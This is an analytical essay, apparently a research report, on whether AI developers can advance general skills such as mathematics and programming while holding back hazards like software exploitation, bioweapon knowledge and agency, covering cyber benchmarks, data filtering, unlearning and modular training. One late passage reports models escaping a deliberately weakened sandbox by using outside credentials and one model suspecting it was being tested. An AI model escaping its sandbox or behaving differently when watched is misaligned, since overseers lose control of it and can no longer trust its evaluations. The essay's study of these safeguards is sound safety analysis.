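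On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased general model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had received about 4,000 problems, roughly 11 for each family. A typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes work had used a large swarm of agents.

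Mathematicians outside OpenAI have checked very little of this so far. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody has independently verified OpenAI's claims. The company consulted an outside group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, not about whether they were correct. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others.

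Lean's kernel has checked the formalised proofs, so there is little doubt that they are valid, but readers still have to check that the Lean statements match the claims and that the results are new. For the other 58%, readers have to check that the arguments are correct and the results are new. Even if a substantial share of those arguments fail, the release would remain strong evidence that a general model can do research mathematics. It doesn't show how the model compares with a specialised prover, because OpenAI hasn't reported giving the same problems to one.

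### What a general model contributes

A general base model gives a prover at least four things: knowledge of the library, the ability to translate from ordinary language, ideas for proofs, and programming habits. A developer could get some of these without a general base model.

Knowledge of Lean's main library, Mathlib, is the easiest to replace. Mathlib contains more than a million lines of code, and a prover has to find the right earlier theorems in it. But it is public, so a developer can train on it directly, as AlphaProof's developer did, or give the prover a search tool. A general model's knowledge of Mathlib can also go out of date. In the AlphaProof discussion thread, a reader found that one of the paper's proofs failed in a newer version of Lean, apparently because a tactic had changed since AlphaProof generated it.

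Translating problems into formal statements requires a good understanding of ordinary language. Developers can avoid this step only if they can generate formal problems automatically, as in geometry, or pay people to write them, which is slow. But the translator doesn't have to be part of the prover. A general model can translate a million problems once, and the developer can then train a narrow prover on the results. The prover would learn from the problems without acquiring the translator's other skills. Someone still needs a general model to do the translation, but people can use the prover without having access to that model.

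Whether provers need general language models for proof ideas is harder to judge. *FIMO* (2023) describes an early method, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, in which a person or a language model writes an informal proof and an automated prover fills in the details of a formal outline. *AIProver* (2026) divides the work similarly, with instructions for a general coding agent to plan the proof, break it into parts, and leave the Lean code to AIProver. A narrow system can do without this help on competition problems, since AlphaProof found its proof of the hardest 2024 problem by search. There is no comparable evidence for research mathematics. AlphaProof Nexus has solved nine Erdős problems, but it includes a general model.

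Even if research mathematics needs informal ideas, a specialized model might be able to supply them. A developer could train a large model only on mathematical writing, Lean and enough ordinary language to read both. If it did mathematics as well as a general model with the same training budget, mathematical ability would not require broad training beyond its prerequisite skills. No developer seems to have tried this at the scale of today's leading models. AlphaProof comes closest, but it is far smaller.

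Much of the recent success of general agents probably comes from working the way programmers do. The large gains in *Formal Conjectures* came from letting models run Lean, read error messages and repair their drafts. A narrow prover can use a fixed loop instead, without editing files or running arbitrary commands. AlphaProof, for example, picks a tactic, gets the new goal and picks another. For now, though, a developer who wants the highest score will use a general coding agent, which can debug and modify other software as readily as it repairs proofs.

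## Coding skill and the ability to attack software

The general coding agents that repair proofs can also search software for flaws. Programming and hacking may be the hardest pair of wanted and unwanted skills to separate, because both depend on working out what code actually does. Anthropic's 2026 releases are a natural experiment, because the company treated cyber skill differently across models for its own reasons.

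Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. The company then tried to reduce this skill in Opus 4.7, a less capable model, and says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It also released another model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

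The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, suggests cyber skill is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. On the institute's hardest set of security puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The earlier GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. Two companies reached the same level within a couple of months, which makes a secret breakthrough at one of them less likely. But both could have trained their models on cyber tasks, so their similar scores don't show that the skill was a by-product.

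Beren Millidge, who trains language models, suspects that Anthropic did that. He calls his explanation "highly speculative" and says he has no inside information. He thinks Mythos Preview was probably the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software. The task suits reinforcement learning because there is an enormous amount of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic had also already built environments in which its models practise programming, and it had experience with cyber tasks from its safety tests.

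Millidge's main evidence is that Mythos Preview's scores rose hugely on cyber tests, substantially on programming and less on most other things. He thinks that a bigger pretraining run produces broad, modest gains, and that a spike in one skill usually means somebody trained for it.

However, a modest general gain in reliability can also cause a spike on cyber tests, even if nobody trained for them. An attack often consists of many steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the attack about 54% of the time.

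Even if Millidge is right, coding and hacking are still linked in another way. Reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never succeeds at the task, and he argues that Mythos Preview programmed well enough to succeed some of the time. A developer who trains a model to program well would then have done much of the work of training it to hack, and could do the rest with fairly little extra effort. Millidge expects that others could bring existing open models to a similar level within about a year, because the limiting factor is training environments rather than model size.

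### Holding back the skill in Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on AISI's hardest puzzles, 20 points below Mythos Preview. This gap is only weak evidence about whether the experiment worked, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview in general.

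Opus 5 provides better evidence because Anthropic published its results on several cyber tests alongside results for an earlier model and a stronger one. The company says that any cyber skill in Opus 5 probably comes from general improvement, since it didn't deliberately train the model for cyber tasks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the model's weakness at exploiting software flaws as deliberate.

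Four of the tests are useful here. In the first, the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and must find a flaw and then exploit it. In the second, it must produce a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The third is similar but uses known flaws in an old version of Firefox. In the fourth, CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, the model must plan and carry out a multi-stage operation in a simulated network.

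The share of the gap that Opus 5 closed is

s = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8),

so a share of 100% means that Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5, and a share of 0% means that it did no better than Opus 4.8.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Open-source targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
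| Firefox trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Full V8 exploits, in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at exploiting them. The open-source test shows this most clearly, because both measures come from the same attempts on the same software. This is likely because finding a flaw resembles ordinary debugging, noticing that code does something its author didn't intend. Turning the flaw into control of a program takes specialised techniques that most programmers never need.

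Opus 5 still produced about 50 times as many full V8 exploits as Opus 4.8, apparently without deliberate practice. A government that expected the skill to stay level because Anthropic had decided not to train for cyber tasks would have been badly wrong. The improvement would also make later reinforcement learning easier, because about one run in four would now succeed and provide something to build on, compared with about one in 200 for Opus 4.8.

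Sonnet 5, a weaker Anthropic model, shows how much general capability matters. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5's cyber skill also probably emerged without targeted training. The model produced no full V8 exploits and completed 3.3% of the multi-stage operations. Anthropic's policy on cyber training, as far as the company describes it, was the same for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but the two models ended up with very different abilities.

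But general capability doesn't determine exploit skill either. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, scored 161. Despite these nearly equal general scores, the two models differed by 36 percentage points in how often they produced a full Firefox exploit. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a developer can raise general capability, including programming, while a hazardous skill lags behind.

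### How far to trust the percentages

The 99% for finding flaws may be too high because the test seems to have a ceiling. Mythos 5.1, a later and stronger model, found a flaw in 78.7% of the open-source targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 completed 17 exploits on the same test, up from 13 for Mythos 5. If the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for any current model, or impossible within the limits of the test, Mythos 5 could be much better than Opus 5 at finding subtle flaws without scoring any higher.

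The shares also depend on the scale, because equal gains in score can represent unequal gains in skill. One alternative scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. If success follows the S-shaped curve that many models of testing assume, equal steps in log-odds correspond to equal steps in capability. On this scale, Opus 5 closed 98% of the gap in finding open-source flaws, 91% in V8 exploits, 56% in Firefox exploits and 45% in multi-stage operations. The order is unchanged, but the V8 result now looks much more like a by-product of general progress.

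The multi-stage figure is the least certain because Anthropic used only nine of CyScenarioBench's challenges. If a model went from never solving one of them to always solving it, its average would rise by 11 points, which is more than Opus 5's 9.3-point gain over Opus 4.8.

### The UK institute's tests show a smaller gap

AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, according to a statement that Anthropic reproduces.

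Opus 5 completed AISI's simulation of an office network in 8 out of 10 attempts. In a version with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. In a simulated industrial control system, it got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed that simulation (in 3 of 10 attempts). AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it had gained access to them.

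These results are hard to reconcile with a large gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Small samples explain some of the disagreement. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%, so the institute could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The tasks also differ. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real networks, so a model can make a lot of progress by patiently applying familiar methods. The V8 and Firefox tests require it to construct a new exploit. Patience and the ability to keep track of a long task are general skills, and the Kimi model that improved on long software projects after training on programming tasks seems to have gained mostly these skills. If this is the explanation, Opus 5 lacked the specialist skill of constructing new exploits, which attacks in the ranges seldom require.

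CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, because it also consists of multi-stage operations and Opus 5 was well behind on it. This may be because its simulated networks include defenders who respond to the attack, whereas AISI says its hardened office network has no active response. The nine challenges may also happen to be unusually hard for Opus 5.

In the institute's tests on these ranges, Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos Preview, whose skill Millidge was trying to explain, less than four months after Anthropic previewed the older model. If Anthropic's account of Opus 5's training is right, a model can reach that level without direct training on cyber tasks, though Anthropic could still have used such training for Mythos Preview.

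### Other explanations for the gap

The size of Opus 5, rather than Anthropic's decision to leave cyber tasks out of training, may have held back its exploit skill. thezvi suspects that a larger model gains more on the most complex and dangerous tasks than on everyday ones, and that this accounts for part of Mythos 5's lead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives the model's price as half that of Fable 5, which is consistent with a smaller model but doesn't prove it. If size is the main cause, leaving out cyber tasks contributed little, but a developer could still advance everyday skills ahead of hacking by improving smaller models.

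The phrase "did not deliberately train" also doesn't rule out accidental training. Opus 5 learned from public and private datasets and from synthetic data generated by other models that Anthropic doesn't name. If Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview was among them, Opus 5 could have picked up some of that model's skill from examples of ordinary programming, and the 99% and 75% would overstate what general progress achieves by itself. The pretraining data probably also included a good deal of public writing about security, unless Anthropic filtered it out.

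Using Opus 4.8 as the baseline could bias the shares in the same direction. Anthropic tried to reduce cyber skill in the previous model, Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.8 kept any of that reduction, its scores are lower than ordinary training would have made them, and part of Opus 5's improvement only recovers lost skill.

A reluctance to attack could have had the opposite effect. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. The company ran the cyber tests with its safeguards off, but switching off filters may not remove a reluctance learned in training. In the V8 test, when Opus 5 stopped before its budget ran out, the test software sometimes prompted it to keep trying. This raised its average only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 stages on the way to a full exploit, which suggests that reluctance was a minor problem.

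Anthropic ran all the tests in the table itself, although outsiders designed some of them. The company benefits if people believe that Opus 5 is less dangerous than Mythos 5, because it can then sell Opus 5 with lighter restrictions. There is no sign that it manipulated the results, and it published unflattering ones, including AISI's. Still, the only independent tests in the comparison showed the smallest gap.

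### Opus caught up within two months

Any separation between general and exploit skill in Anthropic's Opus line did not last. Opus 5, released on July 24, 2026, was well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1 and produced full exploits in 222 of the 410 V8 runs and 98% of the Firefox trials. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 60 days after Opus 5, and says it matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported for Opus 5.5.

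What this means for selective advancement depends on whether Anthropic again left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5.5. If it did, general progress was enough to close the remaining gap, and leaving those tasks out delayed this by about two months. If it included them, the jump may show how quickly targeted training can add exploit skill to a model that already programs well, as Millidge predicted. In either case, thezvi's forecast about Opus 5, that staying smaller and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long", was right.

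Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, again outperformed earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in their searches for new flaws. The strongest models do differ at finding flaws when the test is hard enough, which supports the suspicion that the open-source test had reached its ceiling.

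The exploit tests also leave less and less room for improvement. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the V8 test as essentially saturated. Mythos 5.2 exploited 341 of the 869 real flaws in ExploitGym, a larger test, though some of the rest may be impossible to exploit. Future versions of this natural experiment will need harder tests to show whether an Opus model lags behind a Mythos one.

Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A developer can apparently make a model much less inclined to escape while making it better at attacking software. The result needs some caution, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to suspect that it was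 being tested.

### Fable and Mythos are one model with different access

Fable 5.1 is excellent at programming, but its safeguards make it look fairly poor at hacking. The underlying model still has the hacking ability, so this gap is not evidence of selective advancement. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, and the same is true of the 5.1 and 5.2 versions. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for customers Anthropic has vetted.

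The safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and determines which requests to block. On most of its products, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests instead. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on cyber tests. Opus 4.8 produced two full V8 exploits in 410 runs, while the model that handles Fable 5.1 customers' other requests produced 222.

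Anthropic says that defeating these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, and anyone who defeated them or stole the weights would have the full capability. Limiting the model itself, by avoiding some kinds of training or removing knowledge from the data, would offer some protection even after a theft.

Restricting access can give defenders a capability while keeping it from attackers, which no choice of training could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Companies outside the programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans their software for flaws. OpenAI may be doing something similar. A headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* mentions GPT-6 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit flaws, but the name doesn't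 show whether OpenAI trained it specially or loosened the restrictions on an existing model.

The filters can also distinguish between uses more finely than training can. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let everyone search for flaws in source code, the form programmers write. They block the same search in compiled programs, the form companies usually distribute, because attackers do this more often than defenders do. The two searches may require nearly the same skill.

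Filters also stop some harmless work by legitimate users. Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, so many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. A less capable model can have lighter filters from the start. According to thezvi, Opus 5's filters triggered 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they allowed searches of source code. While Opus 5 remained worse at exploiting flaws, programmers using it got nearly the same general ability as Fable's, with far fewer interruptions.

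## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a general model

Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's post-training didn't stop it from learning to exploit software. Other hazards depend more on specialised facts. Much of what would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, appears in only a small share of scientific writing, so a developer can try to keep it out of the model.

Developers have three ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of a general model. With data filtering, they remove the hazardous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it well. With unlearning, they train a finished model to lose what it knows about the subject. With knowledge localisation, they let the model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to a few parts of the network, which they can then delete.

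### Unlearning and its durability

Unlearning takes the least compute of these methods because it doesn't require a new pretraining run. Researchers often test it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Its scores can overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

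A well-known unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text resembles a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays the same. A related method, circuit breaking, also disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text.

The knowledge usually comes back with a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. Even when they fine-tuned models on harmless Wikipedia text, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a likely reason: safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Similarly, brief retraining restored a skill that had seemed to be gone from the pruned parity networks.

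### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering with medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities but large enough to learn some medicine. They aimed to make the models as bad as possible at medicine without weakening their other abilities. Biology was the hardest subject to protect because it overlaps so much with medicine, just as useful biology overlaps with knowledge of biological weapons.

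Most filters keep or drop whole documents. If a cookery article contains one sentence about food poisoning, a document filter must either keep that sentence or drop the recipes with it. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual medical tokens. In one version, loss masking, the model still received these tokens as input but wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, removal, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

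To filter tokens, they first had to decide which ones were medical. The word alone often doesn't settle this, since "virus" can also mean malicious software. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. With the help of Claude models, they picked out 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly (four standard deviations above average), or if it activated at least one at all and was next to a token already labelled medical. They applied the second rule repeatedly, so the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

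This procedure required too much compute to run on all the pretraining text, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, and its labels differed from the original ones about 11% of the time.

To compare token and document filters, they trained models of 521 million parameters with 3% to 50% of the text removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology ability less than document filtering did. After filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered these models' biology scores but had no noticeable effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities. When the models gave free-form answers to health questions,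 token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The most striking result is that, on medical text, token removal slowed the largest model's learning by a factor of more than 7,000. Filtering whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30. The slowdown is

slowdown = C / C₀,

where C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, or more than nine months, an unfiltered model could reach the same level in medicine after one hour on the same hardware.

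The 7,000-fold difference in compute also corresponds to a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and dividing compute by 7,000 means dividing size by about 84. In medicine, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters performed like an unfiltered one with about 21 million. A model of the same size trained with document filtering performed like an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

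The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters and, by the same arithmetic, used about 1/870 of the largest model's compute. Rathi and Radford seem to have reached 7,000 by extending the unfiltered models' trend line below the smallest one they trained. The factor of 30 doesn't depend on this kind of extrapolation.

A 7,000-fold slowdown raises the model's error on medicine by much less than a factor of 7,000, because error falls slowly as compute grows. If error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown by about 19%. An attacker could also restore the skill with less than 7,000 times the compute by training the model directly on medical text.

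The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They suspect that small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do equally well with the remaining text. Larger models gain more from specialist text, so they lose more when a developer removes it.

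Filtering has much less effect when the rest of the data teaches nearly the same thing. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories, leaving out certain topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an unfiltered model that was 65% of the way through training, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. They measured progress within a single training run, so the comparison with the 7,000-times slowdown is rough. But a story about a deadline shares most of its language with other stories, while a medical paper is full of terms that rarely appear elsewhere.

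### Filtering out biological-threat material

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a subject much closer to the real hazard. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and measured how much of the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions each model acquired.

Their filter began with a list of keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In one version, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version removed all of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

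The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. They then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the papers the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the post-training methods.

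Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. Good training material may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and collecting the related papers cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Filtering therefore seems likely to stop casual attackers and delay capable ones, though the experiment doesn't show how long the delay would be.

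Anthropic's own experiments had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

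Scores on harmless tasks, including chemistry and biology questions, did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The team didn't test whether further training would restore that knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in tests can fail in use. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the classifiers they compared on artificial documents. But when they used it as a second stage after a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model with no filtering. A developer may therefore have to pretrain a model to find out whether a filter works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists high costs and slow feedback among the main difficulties of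 this research.

Some companies already filter their training data, but outsiders can't tell how well. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more limited filtering, for sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

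### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filters remove some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, meaning that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A more lenient filter would keep more harmless documents but also let more hazardous ones through.

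Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a way to tolerate such mistakes. It reserves some parts of the network for the hazardous subject by controlling which parts each piece of text can change. Ordinary training would mix knowledge of that subject with other skills.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and tested it on biology with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer and updated only those parts when the model trained on articles labelled as biology. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The whole network trained normally on everything else, including articles with uncertain labels. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

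The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved parts have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled article on biology mostly changes those parts too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. About 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

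The Wikipedia experiment also measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The strict filter removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 |
| Filtering out biology only | 85 |
| Strict filtering | 92 |
| Localisation, then deletion | 92 |

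Localisation was as durable as strict filtering and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because their models were tiny by current standards.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a programming language). A developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a new run for each. When only half the data had labels, the model performed on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

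Their cybersecurity result is weak evidence about hacking ability, because they measured only how well the model predicted cybersecurity research papers. But it suggests how a company could serve vetted and unvetted customers with one model. The public version would lack the module, whereas Fable 5's safeguards leave the hacking ability in place. The company could also release the weights without the module.

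### Genome models trained without human viruses

Developers have filtered the training data of some released biological models. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, with none from viruses that can infect human cells. The exclusion made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and the effects of changes to them. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the developers of ESM3's open version also filtered out viral sequences. The public server for AlphaFold 3 blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, but this only restricts access and doesn't change the model's ability.

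*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a modest amount of further training on viral sequences quickly closed Evo 2's gap, even for a species left out of that training. The test measured how well the model predicted sequences, which is much easier than designing a working virus. Still, the result shows that filtering is not always as durable as it was in *Deep Ignorance*.

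The difference may come from how much the excluded material has in common with the rest. Evo 2 already knew a lot about how genomes work, and related viruses are very similar, so a few examples could teach it about many others. The facts in the WMDP questions are less connected, so learning one helps less with the next. If this explanation is right, a developer can't assume that a gap will last just because the filter removed every example.

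### Hazards of knowledge and hazards of skill

Filtering training data suits hazards that depend on precise, rare facts. A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it, however a user phrases the request.

Filtering works less well on general tendencies. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxicity to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this problem applies to propensities but not to scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results support that view. When they trained their models to refuse health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered other questions. It may only have needed to detect that the material was unfamiliar.

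Hazardous skills, such as Opus 5's ability to exploit software, are harder to filter out. A developer could remove everything written about attacks, but the model would still learn how code works from ordinary programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive and defensive security as capabilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

Even in biology, a model that reasons well enough might work out missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this as an open question too. Filters are also imprecise, because a classifier detects text about a hazardous subject, which is not always the text that makes a model better at it. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a lot from the few examples that filters miss, which could make filtering less effective at larger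 scales. None of these language-model experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters, so they can't rule this out.

The most practical objection is that someone can give the model the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. An agent that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

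An expert who can find the passage doesn't need the model, but a novice may not understand a technical paper, and a capable model could explain it. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to do more of its reasoning in writing, which gives a monitoring system more to examine. That helps only when the developer runs the model. For open-weight models, O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking made filtered models much worse at using a supplied passage, but none of the defences they tried could resist further training combined with supplied facts.

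A company that keeps its weights private can use this weakness to control access. It can train one model without the hazardous material and put that material in a separate database, which only vetted users can connect to the model. A vaccine researcher could then use the database to get the model's help with dangerous pathogens, while everyone else would use the same model without it and get little help.

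## Can high capability come without agency?

A developer who wants a safer general model could try to leave out agency instead of hazardous knowledge. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals over many steps by choosing and adjusting actions. Some very capable systems have almost none. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts molecular structures. General models can also have far less agency than their knowledge would allow. But a model that predicts the world well already has much of what an agent needs, so someone could fairly easily give it agency by connecting it to tools.

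### Four parts of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. It depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what actions are open to it (its "affordances"). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because they can't act on the world.

Researchers can test agency more easily if they divide it into planning over many steps, acting through tools, persistence, and goals held across situations. They can test planning with tasks in which the most attractive first step leads to a dead end, and tool use by giving the same task with and without tools. To test persistence, they can make some attempts fail and see whether the system tries another way. To test whether it holds goals across situations, they can change the setting and see whether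 it still works towards the same outcome.

| System | Planning over many steps | Acting through tools | Persistence | Goals held across situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | None, since it predicts many steps but chooses none | None | None | None |
| Chat model answering one question | Some, within its reasoning | None | Until it finishes the answer | Few, mostly habits such as refusing some requests |
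| Coding agent | Substantial | Extensive | Often hours | Mostly the assigned task, plus habits from training |
| Chess engine | Very deep, within chess | Only legal moves | Until the game ends | Winning, in any position but only in chess |

The parts of agency need separate tests because a system can have some without others. A chess engine plans chess moves better than any person, but its moves affect nothing outside the game. *AGI isn't just a technology* describes such a program as having limited agency. By contrast, a script that checks a server every minute and restarts it after a crash acts on the world and persists, but doesn't plan.

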